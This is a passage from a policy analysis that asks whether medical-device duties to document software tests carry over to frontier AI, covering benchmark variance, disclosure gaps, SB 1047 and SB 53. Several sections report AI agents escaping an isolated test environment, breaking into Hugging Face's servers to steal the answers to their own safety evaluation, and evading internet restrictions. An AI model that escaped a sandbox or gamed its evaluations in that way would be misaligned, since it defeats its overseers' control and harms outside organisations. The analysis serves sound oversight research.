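These intervals allow only for chance, not for scoring mistakes, and they assume that the attempts are independent. When a test consists of 100 separate questions instead of 100 attempts at one task, the interval covers how the model would do on other, similar questions, not on a rerun of the same ones. Results from a rerun will usually vary less, because the model reliably gets some of the questions right and others wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has warned about this kind of confusion in its *New Report*, which says that common ways of analysing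 benchmark results may conflate different notions of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

### How much scores vary between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs by testing coding agents on the same 500 software problems ten times in each of 12 configurations. The gap between the best and worst run of a configuration ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer that ran its agent once could therefore report a gain of two or three points that was due only to chance.

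Even with the temperature set to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word, one agent's score ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent across runs. Rounding differences and the way computers process many requests together can change a word early in the task, and the agent may then take a different approach to the whole problem. Results on individual problems also vary. One agent solved 34.4 percent of them on an average attempt and 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent all five times.

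Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on the flight-delay task. Results varied more between identical runs of a typical combination than between the averages of the six combinations. When they compared combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

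Other tests give much more consistent results. *cua-speedrun* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same 50 computer tasks five times. The model averaged 90.8 percent and got the same score on 48 of the tasks in every run. *Jais 3* (2026), written by the developers of a family of Arabic language models, reports that almost 90 percent of their results varied by less than a point over three runs. The results that varied most came from a test with only 100 questions.

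Repeating a large quiz will probably give nearly the same score, but repeating a small test or a long task may not. Some tests of dangerous abilities are very small. Reed and colleagues mention a private 33-question bioweapons test in Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. Each question on that test is worth about 3 percentage points.

### Reporting standards and what developers disclose

Developers publish some test results in the system cards, or model reports, that accompany new models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the parts of these reports that cover chemical and biological risks. It has 28 criteria, which the researchers revised after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. For partial credit on elicitation, a report must list the methods the testers used. For full credit, it must also describe how they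 designed the prompts and give the sampling settings and resource limits. Under STREAM, a report should also state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose those scores before running the test, as device makers must.

STREAM grades how well a report describes a test, not how good the test is, so a poor test can earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed report may not allow others to replicate the test, because it may have used a private version of the model or private questions.

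Reed and colleagues, all three of whom worked on STREAM, applied it to the 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but none met the other seven. The researchers found no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no statement of what evidence would overturn a report's conclusions. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and the researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed available. The reports are now old, so current practice may be better.

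A larger and more recent survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), found bigger gaps. It collected about 100,000 published results from leaderboards, developers and independent testers, and grouped them by model, benchmark and measure. At least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing from 96.5 percent, and the temperature was missing from 93.9 percent. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none. The collection may miss settings that developers published elsewhere, but readers would have the same trouble finding them.

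Independent checks were also rare, with only 1.8 percent of model and benchmark pairs having results from more than one party. In 94 of 181 groups of results from several organisations, the scores differed by more than the survey's 5 percent threshold. Some of those differences are presumably due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for, and others come from different test settings. Nobody can tell which differences have which cause without a record of the settings.

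Governments have started to write guidance. NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent practices for reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge". *Frontier Lag* (2026) offers a checklist, VERSIO-AI, for published claims in any academic field about what models can do. These documents are voluntary, and several leave out the tests that most resemble real misuse. The international network's guidance excludes adversarial testing and studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful, and the first version of STREAM does not cover them either.

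### Obstacles to a repeat

A developer may retire a model before anyone wants to repeat a test on it. SB 1047's clause would have required developers to keep the test record but not the model, so an outsider could have had perfect instructions for repeating the test but no model to test.

Preserving the model's weights (its parameters) would solve most of this problem. Anthropic has committed to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays the objection that the commitment lasts only as long as the company, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. Repeating the test would also require the system prompt, the tools, and software that can still run the model.

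A developer can keep a model without letting people test it. Anthropic says in *Model deprecations* that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies, and that it hopes to make past models available again eventually. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, but The Decoder reports no similar commitment for future models. The company's reason is that operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it offers. Running an old model for a few weeks during an investigation should cost far less than offering it to the public indefinitely.

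A second difficulty is that some test material is too dangerous to publish. Good questions about pathogens show which steps matter, and good answers are even more dangerous. This is a reason not to publish the record, but SB 1047's clause required developers only to keep one. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold hazardous details and still get credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then vouches for them in the report. AAIMES Network recommends a general description for the public and more detail for trusted evaluators. Similarly, under the EU's Code, the AI Office receives the full model report, except for anything that national security law requires the developer to remove, while the public gets at most a summary. The drawback is that only a few people can check the work, and they need both expertise and a secure place to do it.

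Developers may also regard their prompts, tools and elicitation methods as trade secrets, since a competitor could use them to get more out of its own models. Confidentiality agreements are the usual answer, and the Code requires outside evaluators to agree to protect commercial information if they need access to it. In return, developers must give them adequate information and time, with at least 20 business days for most tests. What developers provide can include the system prompt, past results and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard levels of access that correspond to the Code's requirements, so that companies and evaluators can agree on what a given test needs. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, because they could not see the confidential details.

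Leaked test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without being any more capable. A leak does not affect a repeat on the original model if that model's training had already ended, but it makes comparisons with later models unreliable. AAIMES Network suggests withholding a large share of each test, because a developer could use even a published sample to generate similar questions for training. The Code also bars developers from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test questions and answers without permission. NIST has launched a programme to test models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. If an independent body holds the questions and runs the tests, others can request a repeat without seeing the questions.

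A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Repeating the test exactly would then reproduce the misleading result, so evaluators also need tests that resemble ordinary use and evidence from actual use.

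## What the evidence says about whether these duties work

Nobody has run an experiment in which some device makers had to validate their software and keep the records while others did not. The duties bind every firm that sells a given class of device, so researchers seldom have a comparison group. They could compare the years before and after a rule, but the products change in the meantime. FDA's explicit requirement to validate the software inside a device took effect in 1997. FDA attributed 7.7 percent of recalls from 1992 to 1998 to software failures. *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2013) attributed almost 23 percent of 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011 to computer-related failures. The increase is more likely to reflect devices' growing dependence on computers and the later study's broader category than any harm from validation.

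Recalls are an awkward measure of whether these duties work, because they count only the failures that someone detected. A maker that logs every complaint and can trace it to a version of the software will find more faults than a maker with poor records, and may recall more products as a result. More recalls could mean that the record-keeping duties are working.

Individual cases give clearer evidence that records can expose wrongdoing. FDA caught Industrial Bio-Test by comparing its reports with its raw data, and AECL could not show that it had tested its repairs to the Therac-25. But we can't tell from such cases how often records help, because fraud concealed by orderly records goes undetected.

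### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

In the United States, makers can often get a device cleared through the 510(k) route without a clinical study. Some AI devices therefore have a study and others don't, which provides the nearest thing to a comparison group. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3 percent. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether FDA had cleared the device before 2020.

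The researchers counted a recall once for every device it covered, which gave 182 recall events for the 60 devices. Of these, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. Seventy-nine came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The comparison is a little unfair, since many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. However, their survival analysis allows for short follow-up and still shows that recalls were concentrated early. About 3.4 percent of devices had a recall in their first year, compared with under 1 percent a year in the fourth and fifth.

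Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell to more hospitals and employ more people to investigate complaints. The same fault in a start-up's program could go uncorrected if only three clinics use it.

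Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices from the same FDA list and found a weaker relationship. The last column gives their estimates, with 95 percent intervals, for a typical radiology device that combines software with equipment and has no safety reports.

| Clinical study reported | Devices | Recalled by August 2024 | Estimated risk of recall within a year |
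|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2 to 12.7) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6 to 16.8) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6 to 19.2) |

In the raw counts, devices without a study were three times as likely to have a recall. In the estimates, their risk is only about a third higher, and the intervals overlap almost entirely. Ren and colleagues estimate that these devices' recall rate is 1.39 times as high, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. They still conclude that missing information was associated with a higher likelihood of recall. They treated an association as evidence if it had at least an 80 percent probability of being in the stated direction, which is a lenient standard.

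Hardware probably explains some of the shrinkage. Makers recalled 12.1 percent of the devices that combine software with equipment, but only 2.1 percent of stand-alone programs. But the model may adjust for too much, because it also controls for problem reports that arrived after sale. If weak testing leads to malfunctions, which lead to reports and then to a recall, holding the reports constant removes part of the effect of testing on recalls.

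It is therefore fairly likely that AI devices without a published clinical study have more recalls, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Some of the difference may be due to the kind of company that runs a study. Neither result measures the effect of the software validation duty, because makers with and without clinical studies had to follow FDA's quality rules. The results bear on whether clinical evidence adds something to those rules.

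### What the public can see

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) also examined what makers disclose about their testing. Makers had reported clinical performance studies for half of the devices by the time of authorisation, and the documents for another quarter stated that there had been none. Most of the studies used existing data, and only 2 percent were randomised trials. Fewer than a third gave results by sex, and a quarter addressed age groups.

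A later article, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, attributes the lack of outcome testing it found to the 510(k) route. That route clears new devices by comparing them with older ones, so a gap in an older device's clinical evidence passes down the chain.

These audits rely on public documents, but a maker's design file is mostly confidential. A company whose public summary mentions no clinical study may still hold thousands of pages of software tests. Not every device needs a randomised trial, since testers can check some programs on stored scans. The audits do show that a hospital choosing between two products often can't tell which maker tested more carefully. Record-keeping duties make the evidence available to inspectors, and buyers benefit only if the inspectors look at it.

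Reports of problems with medical devices on the market go to MAUDE, an FDA database. Manufacturers must file some reports, and doctors and patients may file others voluntarily. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* explains that the database is incomplete and sometimes inaccurate, so researchers can't use it to calculate how common a problem is. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* adds that it is unclear how well the system captures the faults typical of AI. These faults can be harder to notice than a stopped pump. For example, a radiologist who overlooks a tumour that the software also missed may not realise there is anything to report.

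Ren and colleagues combined MAUDE with safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries and found a matching report or notice for only 77 of the 903 devices. Makers had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, compared with 43 of the 903 overall, which suggests that reports and notices can point to real faults. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source. Their makers may have found the faults through their own tests and complaint files, which would support record-keeping duties, or the researchers' search by product name may have missed some reports. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

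Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 were used in ways that differed from what the manufacturer expected, which was the most frequently reported problem. Trials with intended users should catch this kind of problem before sale.

### Reviews of frontier developers' frameworks

Frontier AI has no equivalent of a recall database, so reviewers have mostly graded what companies publish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company could have scored 54 percent by adopting its peers' best practice on every criterion. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without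 saying how to measure severity.

The researchers worked at SaferAI, and one of them had helped propose the scheme behind the criteria. A different scheme could have produced very different percentages. The researchers also graded companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of outside experts grade companies about twice a year on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) used evidence up to early June, five months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), compared with 2.67 in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also barely moved, while xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32. The panel's members choose their own weights, so small changes mean little. The institute found that companies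 were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally, according to the institute.

These laws hold a company to a standard that the company can rewrite. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 framework revisions by seven companies to test how much a reader could learn from the companies' own accounts of the changes. Eight of the revisions came with some explanation, but 64 percent of the material changes in those eight could not be fully identified from it. The companies mentioned the general subject of about half of these changes without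 saying what had changed, and did not mention the rest.

When companies materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or relocated it 75 percent of the time. They were also less open about weakening commitments than strengthening them. For example, Google DeepMind had set a threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates", and the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". A device maker can't loosen a criterion in its predetermined change control plan in this way.

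Readers couldn't fully identify 60 percent of the changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but they show no sign of improvement. No second person independently checked the results, because a language model did the first round of coding and Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, settled the disputed cases.

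### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that the purpose of California's SB 53 is to generate evidence for later policy. It recommends that California strengthen model evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. The report discloses that some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports.

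So far SB 53 has produced little public evidence about incidents. The state will not publish its first annual, anonymised summary of incident reports until 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The advocacy group ARI warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gave officials no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

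The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation in February. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework required models with this rating to have safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had only proxies, not a definitive test, for this ability. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

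The dispute shows why it matters who approves the requirements. An outside assessor reviewing a device before sale could have asked the maker to state precisely when the safeguard applied, whereas under SB 53 a court might have to interpret the company's wording after release.

A more serious case began in July, when OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a letter, a group of state attorneys general said the aim was to steal the answers to the models' own safety evaluation (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They also told OpenAI to preserve its records (Fox Business, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). A general duty to keep test records, like the one California vetoed, would probably have already protected many of them.

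It is uncertain whether SB 53 required a report of the attack. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the bar as high, with reports required for incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, and these might include some escapes. OpenAI itself announced the attack.

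In November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told the state it lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state could have brought its two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, without SB 53 because they rest on older law, and no court has ruled on them. The state seeks court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000 in penalties, whereas a single violation of SB 53 can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has been transparent about the incident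 and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It proposed mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing. In November an expert group convened by Governor Newsom recommended independent testing and a 48-hour deadline, rather than 15 days, for reporting critical incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the group also suggested the state might assign auditors to companies. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

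California has passed laws on who may audit AI. From 2029, auditors who assess compliance with state law must register and keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The laws don't require developers to hire an auditor.

### What compliance costs

Most cost estimates come from people with an interest in the result, and few separate record-keeping from other development costs. In a 2010 survey by Makower, Meer and Denend, more than 200 medical technology companies put the average cost of bringing a 510(k) device to market at about $31 million, including about $24 million for work connected with FDA's requirements. Makower founds and invests in device companies, and the respondents had an interest in lighter regulation. The $24 million also includes testing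 that a responsible maker would do anyway. FDA estimated the savings from adopting ISO 13485 while defending its own reform, and that estimate is of little use for working out the total cost of compliance.

Public debate about the burden on frontier developers has relied more on description than on measurement. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed SB 53, said the bill would force companies to spend "significant time and resources" on hypothetical risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), in an analysis that openly favoured SB 1047, had earlier called that bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

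The committee's reasoning applies better to the laws that passed. CSIS found that the stricter state proposals failed, while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Anthropic explained in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that it endorsed SB 53 partly because the law leaves developers flexibility. A law that requires roughly what companies already do should cost them little. For the same reason, it probably changes little at the companies that were already careful, though it could stop them from quietly dropping those practices.

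Keeping test transcripts is cheap. In the invented network test, each attempt produces at most 200,000 word fragments, or about 0.8 megabytes of text. A million attempts would fill around 800 gigabytes, which costs roughly $20 a month to store at typical cloud prices. Saved copies of the test network and the model would take more space, and dangerous material needs secure storage, but the total cost would still be trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. Running the tests is the expensive part, especially when they need human experts. In the same example, the human baseline and the elicitation together took about 270 hours of skilled work for one test of one ability.

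## Which duties carry over to general-purpose AI and which do not

The duties in device law can be separated fairly easily, though people who ask whether it should apply to AI often treat them as a package to accept or reject. Each duty relies on certain facts about the product, and the two that frontier models most often lack are a single stated task and fixed parameters. To see which duties carry over, one can examine what remains of each when one or both of these facts are missing.

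The tablet-inspection system that keeps learning from its operators has a narrow use but changes over time. A language model that its developer has frozen and offers for any purpose is fixed but general. A chatbot whose developer replaces the model or its hidden instructions every few weeks is both general and changing.

### The duties one by one

| Duty | Narrow but changing | Fixed but general | Neither | Reason |
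|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the test plan first | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over | Testers can always write down what they will try and how they will score it |
| Record the results | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over | What happened in a test does not depend on what the product is for |
| Identify the version | Carries over, at every update | Carries over | Carries over, at every update | Software has an exact state at any moment |
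| Keep the records | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over | The period needs only a dated event to start it |
| Report incidents | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over | People can notice harm without knowing the intended use |
| Undergo an audit | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over | An auditor compares the company's claims with its records |
| Set acceptance criteria | Carries over | Needs adapting | Needs adapting | Without a task, the criteria must come from named harms or an earlier version |
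| Use representative test data | Carries over, with fresh data as inputs shift | Needs adapting | Needs adapting | Testers can sample today's uses but not every possible use |
| Retest after a change | Needs adapting, with tests before every update | Needs adapting, but only at each release | Needs adapting, with tests before every update | Nobody can trace which behaviour a retraining affected |
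| Validate for an intended use | Carries over, version by version | Fails | Fails | There is no specific use to validate against |
| Cover the input space | Carries over | Fails | Fails | Nobody can describe the inputs |
| Trace every hazard to code and test | Partly carries over | Fails | Fails | The list of hazards has no end, and training leaves no code to point to |

The first six duties carry over because a company can perform them without knowing what its customers will do. Incident reporting is harder in practice, because two or three companies may stand between an injured person and the developer of a model, whereas a hospital complains directly to the maker of its pump. *Safe before sale*, a 2023 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examines what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. It recommends that companies building on a model, and professionals who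 use it, also disclose incidents, including near misses.

A developer also has to detect its own incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of its models' attack on Hugging Face until a week later. OpenAI then added more monitoring. When an agent later used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, the new system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring can report an incident later without missing the deadline.

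Setting acceptance criteria is the hardest duty to adapt. The criteria can come from a list of named harms or from comparison with the previous version. A tester can check whether a new model lies more often than the old one without deciding what either is for. The risk of comparing versions is gradual decline. If each release may be one percentage point worse than the last, performance can fall ten points over ten releases without any of them failing a test. The 510(k) route, which clears medical devices by comparison with older ones, has a similar weakness. The obvious remedy is to also compare every release with one fixed reference version.

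The criteria should also be paired, as they were for the hypothetical detector of bleeding in head scans. An AI agent that asks its user's permission at every step would pass any test of staying within its instructions but would be impractical to use, so that test should be paired with one that checks for unnecessary requests.

A developer can sample real conversations as test data. By the formula for a clean run, 30,000 conversations without a dangerous answer would support a claim that the rate of such answers is no more than about 1 in 10,000. If the service handles 100 million conversations a day, that rate still allows up to about 10,000 dangerous answers daily. A pass mark that is acceptable for a hospital pump may therefore be far too lax for a chatbot, because the chatbot has so many more users. The sample also reveals little about what a determined attacker could do, so the developer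 needs adversarial tests as well.

Retraining a general-purpose model means repeating every test, and the number of possible tests has no natural limit. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a sensible substitute in which each new model is tested against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing. This set should grow with every incident, though it can only catch known weaknesses that return.

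Traceability breaks in two places, only one of which is due to the model's breadth. The list of hazards for a general-purpose model never ends, so the links from hazards to requirements are always incomplete. The link from requirement to code breaks even for the narrow tablet inspector, because no identifiable group of its parameters detects cracks. The factory can still link each hazard to a requirement, a test and a result, which is most of what a reviewer needs. A frontier developer can do the same for any harm it has named. For example, it can link the pathogen to a limit on the help the model may give, and that limit to the 600 questions and their score.

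### Where a fixed model matters more than a narrow one

The breadth of a system's task doesn't affect how long its test results stay valid. Last year's failure rates still apply to a frozen general-purpose model if people ask it the same sorts of questions. The tablet inspector has a much simpler task, but its test results can be out of date within a week because it keeps learning.

The version records required also depend mainly on whether the model stays fixed. A frozen model needs one digital fingerprint. Two tablet-inspection models that update themselves every night in separate factories produce 730 versions a year, and anyone investigating why one of them accepted a cracked tablet on 9 May needs that model's version from that day.

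A developer can keep a model fixed, name each version, announce changes in advance and let customers stay on the old version for a while. Narrowing a general-purpose model, however, would mean selling a different product. Legislators who want better evidence about AI will therefore probably get more from rules on versions and notice of changes than from asking developers to specify intended uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that developers document planned and foreseeable modifications and share them with the companies that build on their models. This resembles a predetermined change control plan without the government's approval, and the maker of a symptom checker could learn from it that its test results will soon be out of date.

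### The argument from precedent

During the debate over SB 1047, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended the bill by pointing to other industries. Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, noted that people take it for granted that the state can sue over cars, airplanes and medicine. A similar argument for test records runs as follows:

1. Makers of software that can kill people must document the tests they run on it.
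2. Frontier models can do comparable harm.
3. The duty to document tests does not rest on any feature that frontier models lack.
4. Therefore the developers of frontier models should have to document their tests.

The conclusion does not imply that anyone can validate a frontier model, or that such a model should need government approval before release.

Even if all three premises hold, the duty on device makers could itself be a bad rule, since the studies of recalls offer little evidence that device records prevent injuries. But anyone who opposes a similar duty for AI models on this ground should also favour repealing the rule for devices such as pumps. Keeping records of tests that a company has already run is also easier to justify than device regulation as a whole, because the records cost little and have exposed fraud.

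### Models or applications

Some developers have no duty to document their tests, even when their software ends up in a product that can kill people. FDA's quality rules exempt component makers, and the developer of an operating system does not owe the agency test records merely because hospitals use it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng based much of his case against SB 1047 on a similar distinction between a technology and the products built with it.

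Writing in TIME shortly before the veto, Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than its motor. A motor manufacturer cannot guarantee that no customer will ever build a bomb, so a law that held it liable for the bomb would be impossible to comply with. Ng thought that benefits and harms almost always come from particular applications and that legislators should regulate those, as Congress had begun to do with pornographic deepfakes. He also argued that compliance costs would discourage companies from releasing open models, which academics need to find safety problems and propose solutions. *Blenders versus bombs*, an article that uses the same comparison, grants that some applications, such as those in health care, are risky.

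Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists whether to regulate development or use among the genuine disagreements about the bill. Ng is surely right that a developer cannot guarantee what its customers will do. That is a good objection to strict liability, but a much weaker one to a duty to keep test records, because keeping records doesn't require a developer to guarantee anything about its customers. Motor manufacturers also test their motors and publish ratings, which blender companies rely on.

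Some component makers also have safety duties of their own. Suppliers of basic components for American nuclear plants must keep their evaluations of defects, and an aircraft engine needs its own certificate before it can be installed on an airliner. Ng could fairly answer that these suppliers know their product will be used somewhere dangerous, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may not. These precedents therefore support a duty on model developers only if the developers can foresee dangerous uses, as those who publish tests of whether their models help with pathogens plainly can.

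Ng's division also leaves out harm that involves no application. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI, with no customer and no product. Fortune reports that a model OpenAI had not released or named played a key role. Mint reports that many of the publicly known security incidents with agents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. If only application makers have duties, nobody had a duty to document tests of those models.

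The worry about open models is harder to dismiss. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly all academics and start-ups, but the bill's retention period had no clear end for the few companies that spend that much on a model and then let anyone download it.

### Newsom's veto and the measure of danger

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Newsom objected mainly to the bill's use of the cost and amount of computation to identify dangerous models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, Newsom argued, and the public could get "a false sense of security". The bill also did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.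 Newsom wrote that any rule should rest on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

Newsom is right that computation is a crude measure. A medical device's class depends on its intended use and risks, not on how much it cost to develop. But if small models can also be dangerous, the natural response is to cover more models, not to exempt the largest. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test even less related to danger. Perhaps he accepted the threshold because the new bill's duties were lighter.

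The point about settings applies to systems that rank job applicants or score borrowers, because the harm depends on the decision the system informs. It is a poor fit for the harms named in SB 1047, since someone who asks a chatbot about pathogens at home is in an ordinary setting, makes no official decision and need not enter sensitive data.

Under SB 1047, a developer would have assessed the model itself, and would not have repeated the pathogen test when a customer began sorting emails with it. The complaint about basic functions would be a strong objection to making developers validate every use of a model, which the bill did not do. *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That slightly understates the bill, which would also have prohibited releasing a model with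 an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Test records are a large part of the evidence Newsom was asking for. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's view that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them. Evidence about AI may likewise be slow to appear if a state waits for it before requiring anyone to collect it.

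The premise that frontier models can do comparable harm is plausible but unproven, and it needs more support than an analogy with drugs. The Ada Lovelace Institute drew on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, and judged that such models are at least as complex as the FDA's riskiest class of device and may pose risks as severe. It also conceded that the exact risks were unclear and that methods for modelling them were poor or did not exist. The models of 2026 are much more capable than those it examined, and they have since broken into other organisations' computers, but this does not show that they could cause mass deaths.

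Device engineers handle this kind of doubt by assuming the worst, as when they assign software a safety class under IEC 62304. The same approach would put a model that might help someone spread a pathogen in the strictest class until tests gave good reason to move it to a less strict one.

A pump kills when it malfunctions, but a model can cause harm while working well, for example by giving excellent advice on making a pathogen. Testers must therefore look for dangerous abilities as well as faults, and the record has to describe how thoroughly they tried to elicit those abilities. The reason for keeping records still applies to general-purpose AI, but the duty is more demanding.

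### What FDA's method needs from a product

The table supports the premise that documenting tests does not require a narrow or fixed product, but it does not support the same premise about validation. Two studies of the FDA written with AI in mind draw a similar distinction.

The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's approach translates most directly to AI applications, where someone can check whether a product is safe and effective. For the underlying models, it warns that identifying every possible harm in advance may be impossible, and suggests that the way financial regulators treat systemic risk might be a better guide. It takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency. It concludes that record-keeping and documentation duties like the FDA's would be a "step-change" by themselves, because they would make companies examine their own work and give enforcers records to use later.

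The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that the FDA mostly judges safety and effectiveness in narrow contexts, but it still recommends that developers get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. This approval would include an outside audit, and high-risk applications would need a second approval. *An FDA for AI?*, a Tech Policy Press article by the same researchers, argues that an approval requirement gives the regulator valuable information before risks spread and puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also credits the requirement with much of what the FDA has learned over the years.

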